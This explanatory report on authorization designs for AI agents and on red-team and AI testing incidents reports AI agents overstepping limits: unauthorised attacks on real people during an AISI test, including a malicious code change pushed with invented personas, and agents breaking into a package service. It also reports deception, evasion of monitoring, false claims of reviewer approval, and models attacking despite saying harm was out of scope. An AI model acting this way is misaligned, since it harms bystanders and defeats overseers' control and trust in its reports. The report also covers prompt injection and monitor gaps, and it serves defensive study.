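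The figures in the table leave out SEAGENT's memory component. In a separate test with it switched on, the share of correct calls was 68% for SEAGENT, compared with 73% for the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues call this drop modest, but on two-tool tasks the share fell from 74% to 50%. Tasks also took up to three times as long, mostly because the component adds a fixed delay, which makes up a larger share of the time in short conversations. In longer tasks shared among several agents, the component reduced the text the models had to process by roughly a third. Checking the rules took only 3 to 6 milliseconds in those tests, but no rules were in force because the simulated tools lacked the details needed to label them.

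### Showing an agent fewer tools

SEAGENT lets an agent see all its tools and intervenes when it picks the wrong one. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a method that hides most of the tools instead. For example, an agent that has to summarise an email doesn't need a tool for deleting it, so the method hides that tool.

Each tool comes with a description of what it needs, what it produces and how risky it is. For a risky tool, the description also lists facts that must be established before the tool can be used. To reply to an email, for example, an agent has to search for the message, read it, draft an answer and send it. The sending tool stays hidden from the agent until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

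To choose the next tool, the method looks for the cheapest route to the goal. The cost of a route is

number of steps + λ × total risk,

where a low-risk tool counts 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The company sets λ according to how cautious it wants to be. At the default of 2, a single high-risk step costs 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the method prefers any safe route of up to eight steps.

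Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 simulated tasks with a library of 100 tools. An agent that could see every tool had 26 risky ones in view at each step. With their method, it had 0.18 on average and still finished every task. They then planted instructions to make a high-risk call in 80 of the tasks, using three wordings for each, and ran them on seven language models. The models made the planted call in 25% of trials when they were shown whatever tool came next on the shortest route, and in none when risky tools also needed authorisation. This added about 17% to the text the models had to process.

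All seven models scored exactly 25% and 0%. These scores are weak evidence about the models themselves, because the risky tool was visible in a quarter of the trials and absent in the rest, and a model can't call an absent tool. Iyer and Babu make clear that the protection fails if an attacker can forge the authorising facts, for example if the text of an email can mark its own sender as confirmed.

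The salary request would probably get through here too, because the method treats read-only tools as low-risk and requires no authorisation for them. But unlike SEAGENT, it would let a company add the missing condition by labelling the salary tool high-risk and requiring a trusted check that the requester works in personnel. The tool would stay hidden from anyone else.

### Why hiding a tool is not the same as authorising a call

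An agent that handles refunds must at some point have access to the refund tool, and a planted instruction can then change the amount or the account. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that developers confuse deciding which tools an agent can use at all with deciding whether to allow a particular call, with its specific values and for a specific person. Checking that an account number is correctly formatted is not enough for the second decision, because the account may still belong to a thief.

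Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent has. By default, none checks the values in each tool call against a policy and refuses anything the policy does not cover. Developers can add such a check, and Stripe's servers may run other checks that are not in the public code.

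Mellafe Zuvic's alternative, ScopeGate, sits between the agent and its tools. It checks that the tool and any restricted values, such as account numbers, are on approved lists, and that any payment is below a ceiling. For actions that must not happen twice, it also requires a unique key. It refuses any call that fails these checks or causes an error. No language model makes the decision or writes the policy, because an instruction that corrupted the call could otherwise corrupt the policy too.

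ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that learned from each refusal. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test. These numbers are small, and ten calls are too few to show how often the policy would block legitimate calls in a busy payments department. The prepared attempts exposed a fault in an earlier version, which had accepted an invalid amount, so even a short list of checks needs testing.

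Iyer and Babu describe their method as a complement to checks on individual calls, and they list wrong values in an authorised call among the things it cannot prevent. Hiding tools reduces the number of calls that can go wrong, but the remaining calls still need checks.

That check must also account for who is asking. ScopeGate's published procedure compares a call with a policy but does not look up the user. It could stop the salary request if the company loaded a different policy for each employee's session, and this employee's policy allowed access only to their own pay. With a single policy for all staff, it would have the same gap as SEAGENT.

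### Grants of authority that can only shrink

The most direct approach to the salary request starts from the user's authority instead of the agent's. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes a broker, a program that issues and checks grants of authority. These grants resemble the tickets that Hardy preferred to lists of permissions.

After the user logs in, the broker issues a grant for the task, tied to that user. If the agent passes part of the task to a second agent, the broker issues a new grant, which can leave out permissions from the first but never add any. Each grant expires quickly and works only for the program that received it. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the grant without consulting a language model and records the chain of grants back to the user. Cancelling a grant also cancels those made from it.

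Suppose the employee may read the staff directory and their own payslips. The employee can grant the first agent both permissions, and that agent might pass on only the directory permission to a second agent that looks up phone numbers. Neither agent can read everyone's salaries, even though the first has its own access to the personnel database, because the employee never had that permission to give.

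Dantuluri and Sundi compared the broker with a setup in which every agent receives the same powerful credential. In 2,000 random scenarios, an attacker who took over a second agent could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated company with the shared credential, but an average of 1.5 with the broker. The size of the gap follows largely from the test's design, since the broker allows exactly what the grant contains and the shared credential allows everything. More usefully, the damage with the broker stays the same as the company grows. Each of the broker's checks took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

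The broker also accepted none of 200,000 forged grants. In another test, as its designers expected, it accepted a stolen grant from an attacker who could also impersonate the program that owned the grant. The broker therefore can't be more reliable than the system that identifies programs. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, though the version they tested is a separate program of about 160 lines.

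The hard part is deciding what the first grant should contain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that a request such as "triage these tickets" states a goal without listing the permitted operations. An administrator who makes that request could, in principle, delegate every power they have. The broker would keep the agent within the grant, but somebody would still have to make the grant narrow.

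Details can also get lost when agents pass a task along. Surapani and colleagues describe agents that summarise a task before handing it on, so the last agent in the chain may hold a valid credential but no record of what the user wanted. Siu and colleagues leave this problem open because their framework covers one agent working for one user.

### Somebody has to write the labels

All these designs rely on people to describe tools and permissions correctly. Ji and colleagues had a language model propose labels and people correct them. On 80 tools, agreement between the model's labels and the people's was 0.95 overall, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For sensitivity, which all four rules depend on, it was 0.77. For example, the model rated a tool for opening web pages as low sensitivity, but people rated it moderate. With the lower rating, the rule against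 acting on outside text would not apply.

Checking 80 tools by hand is manageable, but Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public collections, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool can also change after somebody has labelled it. If a calendar service adds a function that sends email, an agent connected to it gains that ability even if the company using the agent never changes its own code.

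SEAGENT's labels are also fixed and belong to the tool, so every email an agent reads has the same integrity label, whether it comes from the finance director or a stranger. A company might also reasonably label its own help desk "local", and the first rule, which covers only external tools, would then not apply to the tickets customers write. Ji and colleagues suggest updating labels while the system runs, but point out that fixed labels make SEAGENT's decisions predictable and easy to audit.

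### Harmless steps that add up

An agent might copy a confidential file into a project folder and later, for an unrelated reason, open the folder to everyone. Siu and colleagues use a similar case to show that two actions can together expose a file even when each serves the user's task. Both actions in this example would pass the researchers' four checks.

The salary database could also reveal an individual's salary without any file being involved. Suppose the company lets staff ask for average salaries but not individual ones. If five people in a team earn 50,000 on average, their total is 250,000. If four of them earn 48,000 on average, their total is 192,000, so the fifth earns 58,000. An agent could give out both averages within its permissions.

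SEAGENT's graph can connect steps within a round, and its memory can restore some earlier links, but someone must already have written a rule for the dangerous combination. Iyer and Babu rate the risk of each tool separately and leave combinations to future work. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the field's main unsolved problems. A company could cap the number of salary questions an agent answers in a day, but an employee might spread the questions over several days, and a payroll clerk might need to ask hundreds in one.

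### Agents with aims of their own

SEAGENT's second assumption, that agents escalate only when hostile outside input prompts them, did not hold at OpenAI in 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and no outsider had told them to attack anything. Ji and colleagues' rules would have offered limited protection there, because they block a sensitive action only when something untrusted comes before it. They don't cover an agent that decides by itself to misuse a trusted tool. Programming agents would also need an exception to the first rule, because their work includes downloading packages and then running them.

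Siu and colleagues do include agents that invent their own goals. In their framework, such an agent has taken instructions from itself, which it has no authority to give. To detect this, a company would again have to know what caused the agent to act.

Limits that don't depend on the agent's motives are more promising. ScopeGate blocks a payment to an unapproved account whether the agent is following a planted instruction or its own plan, and the broker works the same way. Dantuluri and Sundi designed the broker assuming that an attacker completely controls the agent's model, so an agent with its own goals can do no more through it than that attacker could.

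*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. The test environment gave the agents more access than the testers meant them to use, so they did not have to escape from it. An access grant covering only the machines in the challenge would have stopped actions like these.

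But Dantuluri and Sundi also assume that the broker works correctly and that an attacker can't control it. That may not hold, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the package service that was supposed to keep them off the internet. A broker that approves every action in a company has more reach than almost any other program there, so it needs to be protected like a critical system. The broker also doesn't stop an agent that pursues its own goal using only the permissions it was granted.

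### Official guidance

Official standards for agents' permissions are at an early stage. NIST's February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), is a draft and sets no rules. It proposes a project that would adapt existing identity and access management systems for use with agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, Galluzzo (2026) reported in November in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

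NIST began a series of posts on the subject in August. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. In September, NIST also finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). These apply to tokens in general, including the kind that intruders copied from Okta's support files.

NIST's advice to give each agent its own identity and narrow permissions would make the logs clearer, but it doesn't solve the problem of the salary request, because a database that recognises the agent still needs the identity of the employee it is working for. Dantuluri and Sundi note that an existing standard, OAuth Token Exchange, can record in a single credential that one party is acting on behalf of another. A company could use it now to pass the employee's identity to the personnel database, as long as the database is set up to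 check it.

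## Testing whole paths: red-team exercises and trials of AI agents

A company can test whether its personnel database checks an employee's identity by sending a request that the database should refuse. But this tests only one action. The same employee might find the database's password on a shared drive without anyone noticing. To find out whether that could happen, someone has to start from an ordinary account and try to reach the critical system, while someone else records how the defenders respond.

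In 2023 the red team of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran this kind of test on a large federal agency without warning its security staff. CISA published the results in July 2024 without naming the agency. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) nearly ran a similar test by accident, when AI agents taking a hacking test targeted real people.

### The rules of SILENTSHIELD

CISA calls this type of assessment SILENTSHIELD. By law, CISA may look for threats in federal systems without first telling the agency that runs them or getting its permission.

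The exercise lasted about eight months. For the first five, the team imitated intruders working for a foreign state. Its goal was to take over the system that controls the agency's Windows accounts and find routes into other networks. It then imitated a wider range of intruders, many less skilled, to see what would attract the defenders' attention. In the last three months it met regularly with the agency's staff to improve their defences.

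Some ground rules made the exercise safer and more informative. The team could report urgent problems to a few "trusted agents" at the agency. Staff who found something suspicious could ask whether it was the red team's work, a procedure called deconfliction. The team did not delete system logs, so the defenders could reconstruct events afterwards. During the joint phase, CISA withheld the names of the machines and files it had used so that staff would develop their own ways of finding them.

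The red team first got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. The team promptly told the trusted agents, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch. The agency also did not investigate the affected servers thoroughly. CISA says a thorough investigation would have turned up evidence of the team.

### Backups, a scanner and a shared drive

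The team used the web server to reach a group of machines running the Solaris operating system. It took full control of them but had no credentials for the agency's Windows network. The team got into that network separately, with a phishing email to an employee who dealt with the public.

Routine services helped the team on both the Solaris machines and the Windows network. On the Solaris side, old backup files that anyone could read exposed a privileged account with a weak password. The team reached the other Solaris machines through a security scanner's account, which logged in to every machine to look for flaws. On the Windows network, a former employee had left a file of passwords on an open shared drive. Two of the most powerful accounts in the file had kept the same passwords for more than eight years. The team used them to access servers that monitored the network and managed its software,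 and eventually controlled every Windows account.

The agency's most sensitive servers had no noticeable extra protection. The team also used the agency's connections with other federal organisations to reach a machine at one of them. CISA says ordinary audits rarely test such routes, partly because the networks have different owners and the legal agreements are complicated.

Heat-ray maps logins, group memberships and administrative rights, so it could have found some of these paths in advance. It would have missed the password file on the shared drive because it doesn't map documents.

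Some defences did slow the team down. The agency's identity management system blocked several common ways of reusing stolen credentials, but some accounts were not enrolled in it. The team also could not move from the Solaris machines to the Windows machines without Windows credentials. Once it had them, it showed that it could do so undetected.

### Five months of missed warnings

The defenders saw signs of the red team during the first phase, although CISA wrote in its summary that they did not detect it. Security software caught several of the team's programs, including the one in the first phishing email, but staff did not always review its alerts. System administrators noticed odd behaviour on the Solaris machines and spent weeks investigating without the security operations centre knowing. The red team could see the investigation, so it moved its tools and carried on. The agency's forensics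 team also wrote a report on the web server break-in, but it covered only the vulnerable servers and left out the administrators' findings.

Several people had therefore noticed part of the intrusion, but nobody had put the parts together. After five months, the red team ended the phase by announcing itself to the security operations centre, which did not appear to be investigating the exercise. Five months is therefore the minimum time the team could have stayed.

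The agency had other evidence it did not use. A bug made one of the team's tools send 8 gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's monitoring tools did not flag it as unusual. Staff did not monitor which internet addresses their machines looked up, because they believed their parent organisation was doing so. They had also moved some critical records into long-term storage without analysing them.

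The agency kept its logs for only 60 to 90 days and its quarantined files for 30 days. By the time the red team announced itself, many records of its entry would have been gone.

### What a whole-path test measures

Testing a single action shows whether the system allows a request and whether an alarm goes off. Testing a whole path also shows how long detection took, how far the intruder had got by then, and whether anyone responded.

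Suppose an intruder needs five steps to reach a payroll server, and each step has a 50% chance of setting off an alarm. If the chances are independent, at least one alarm goes off about 97% of the time. But if staff follow up only one alarm in ten, the chance that they respond to any of them is about 23%. Even an alarm at every step would raise that chance to only 41%. If staff followed up half of the existing alarms instead, it would rise to 76%.

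The federal agency had this kind of problem. Some warnings came early, at the web server and the first phishing email, when a proper response could have prevented most of what followed. The agency would have passed a test that checked only whether its security software recognised the phishing file.

What an agency needs to fix also depends on where it first detects intruders. If it detects them only on its most sensitive servers, it needs better monitoring of ordinary machines. If it detects them on the first laptop but does nothing, it needs someone who reads the alerts and has the authority to act on them.

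One exercise cannot show how often real intruders would succeed. The five months depended on this team's skill and choices, and a team that finds no path may have missed one. Repeated exercises can also mislead. The agency's defenders had become good at catching internal red teams that used particular methods, but CISA's different methods got past nearly all of their detection rules.

### What CISA told the agency to change

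CISA recommended stronger network segmentation, fewer connections from internal machines to the internet, separate accounts and servers for different kinds of administrator, and written procedures for handling alerts. It also advised investigators to treat a suspected compromise as a confirmed breach and to assume that the intruder can move to other machines. It said they should discuss the breach where the intruder cannot read their messages, because the tested agency's staff had discussed their investigations using accounts on the compromised network.

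The most ambitious recommendation was to establish what activity is normal and flag or block the rest, instead of searching for signs of known attacks. CISA argues that lists of known threats mostly produce unmanageable noise. But flagging unusual activity also produces many false alarms when real intrusions are rare, as the figures for lateral movement show. The tested agency also had no standard set of administrative tools and no proper inventory of approved software, so it would have had to decide what was normal before it could detect what wasn't.

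The agency removed more than 30% of its service accounts as unnecessary, rebuilt some groups of servers from scratch and began monitoring its servers for unusual internet connections. Removing accounts may bring the most benefit for the effort of these changes, because the agency no longer has to monitor the deleted accounts.

CISA also asked software makers to stop charging extra for security logs and to eliminate default passwords.

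Other organisations can volunteer for a similar test. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes one that a critical infrastructure operator requested to assess how well it detected and responded to intruders. According to CISA (2024), the red team reached a dashboard for the operator's industrial equipment.

### AISI's 122 runs

According to its *Incident Report*, AISI, a government body that tests advanced AI models, wanted to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, not to find out whether agents would exceed their instructions. A cyber range is a simulated network where an agent has to complete a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total. It gave the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking requests.

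In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these runs involved the company's model, Mythos 5. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
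| The other five together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall 8% depends heavily on how often AISI ran each model. The zero for the other five models is also weak evidence, because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaves in one run in ten would have a 39% chance of not misbehaving in any of nine independent runs.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions in these runs, but most of the 19 came from one agent's sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI's agents had shared discoveries in much the same way through the package service.

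In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. A proposed change is a low-privilege channel because almost anyone can submit one and it has no effect until a maintainer accepts it. AISI found no resulting harm but concedes that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

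The unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July, so detection took up to three days. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had no system monitoring the runs for this kind of behaviour. Staff began checking the agent's work within minutes of the alert, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The federal agency did much less, despite having far more time and more warnings.

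Faults in the test explain some of the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to conclude wrongly that no permitted solution existed. AISI also had not told the agents to leave real people alone. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

AISI warns that the figures come from a few events under unusual conditions and do not show how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. They also come from a configuration the public cannot use. It is fair to conclude that agents can do this without being asked, which is reason enough to design tests that assume they might.

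### Asking the model and watching it work

Mythos 5 had written during the incident that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested how much this mattered (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They recreated the point just before the agent submitted the malicious change, using software to simulate the outside world so that nothing reached the internet. They then edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

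After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it simply continued the task, it carried on with the attack in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models. Even so, a company that tested an agent only by asking what it would do could easily approve one that acts differently halfway through a long task.

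The seventh model, Opus 5.5, did not attack. The researchers suspect this was partly because it recognised more often that its behaviour might be being tested. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. In separate simulations that AISI reported in September, it made unauthorised attacks of this type more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

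A model might behave worse in real use than in a simulation, or better if it attacked in the simulation because it believed nobody there was real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. This seems right, since Mythos 5 also wrote that real people were part of a simulation.

### METR's 44 incidents

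The research organisation METR has collected cases from many settings instead of running one test. According to The Decoder, METR published its count of 44 incidents in May 2026, in a study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, but excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Eighteen cases came from METR's own tests of what models can do, where it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept those that looked most interesting in a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, and METR believes most of these happened in real use. Companies supplied the last two anonymously.

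METR graded each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. An agent at the lowest level stays within the task's bounds, and one at the highest resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. An AI model then scored the incidents within each level.

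Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if somebody had applied it.

This is encouraging, but an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents. The count also cannot show which company's agents are safest. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post, but that may be mostly because Anthropic publishes more detail.

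The count has no denominator, so it gives no rate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success, each in about 2% of sessions. Some agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Each rate represents about 170 sessions, far more than METR's whole list, although the two studies used different definitions. The sessions came from a public dataset and the research group's own work, so the rates may not hold in a bank or a hospital.

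AI control evaluations test whether oversight catches an AI system's harmful actions.

### Tests that leave out routine services

A test can reveal only the paths that its environment contains. An agent on an isolated machine with no ticket queue, calendar or package service cannot misuse any of them, so a good result there is weak evidence of how the agent would behave in an office that has all three. If AISI had run the same challenge without internet access, it would have learned nothing about how the agents treated maintainers of public software.

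*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that completing a task proves a system can do at least that much, but it is unclear how well the ability carries over to other settings. A failure proves less, because the agent might succeed with a tool the test did not provide.

Testers also tend to leave out services that nobody considers part of the system under test, such as OpenAI's package service and the federal agency's links to its partners. A useful first step is to list everything that the agent, or the account it uses, can send messages to or read from, including services that seem unimportant.

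A serious objection to including all of this in a test is that it takes a lot of work and can put outsiders at risk. SILENTSHIELD took specialists eight months and kept the agency's staff busy for three of them. AISI's open internet connection made its test more realistic but exposed strangers to fake identities and malicious code. Afterwards, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, introducing live monitoring and changing how it designs tests.

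AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. This rules out running an agent on real services and relying on its training to restrain it. Testers can instead build copies of a company's ticket queue, calendar and package service inside a closed network and fill them with invented records. The agent then has realistic paths to follow, none of which reaches a real person. The copies cost money to maintain and grow less like the originals over time, and a capable model may recognise them as copies.

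An agent in a closed environment can also learn more than the environment's builders intend. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its human operators and part of its research timeline, despite some initial countermeasures.

A company that doesn't have eight months can use human testers to test part of a path. It could give an authorised tester an ordinary contractor's login, agree which systems are off limits and who can stop the exercise, and tell only a few managers. After two weeks, the tester's notes would show how far the tester got with the login. The company could compare the notes with its own alerts to see when the first alert arrived and what the person who received it did next.
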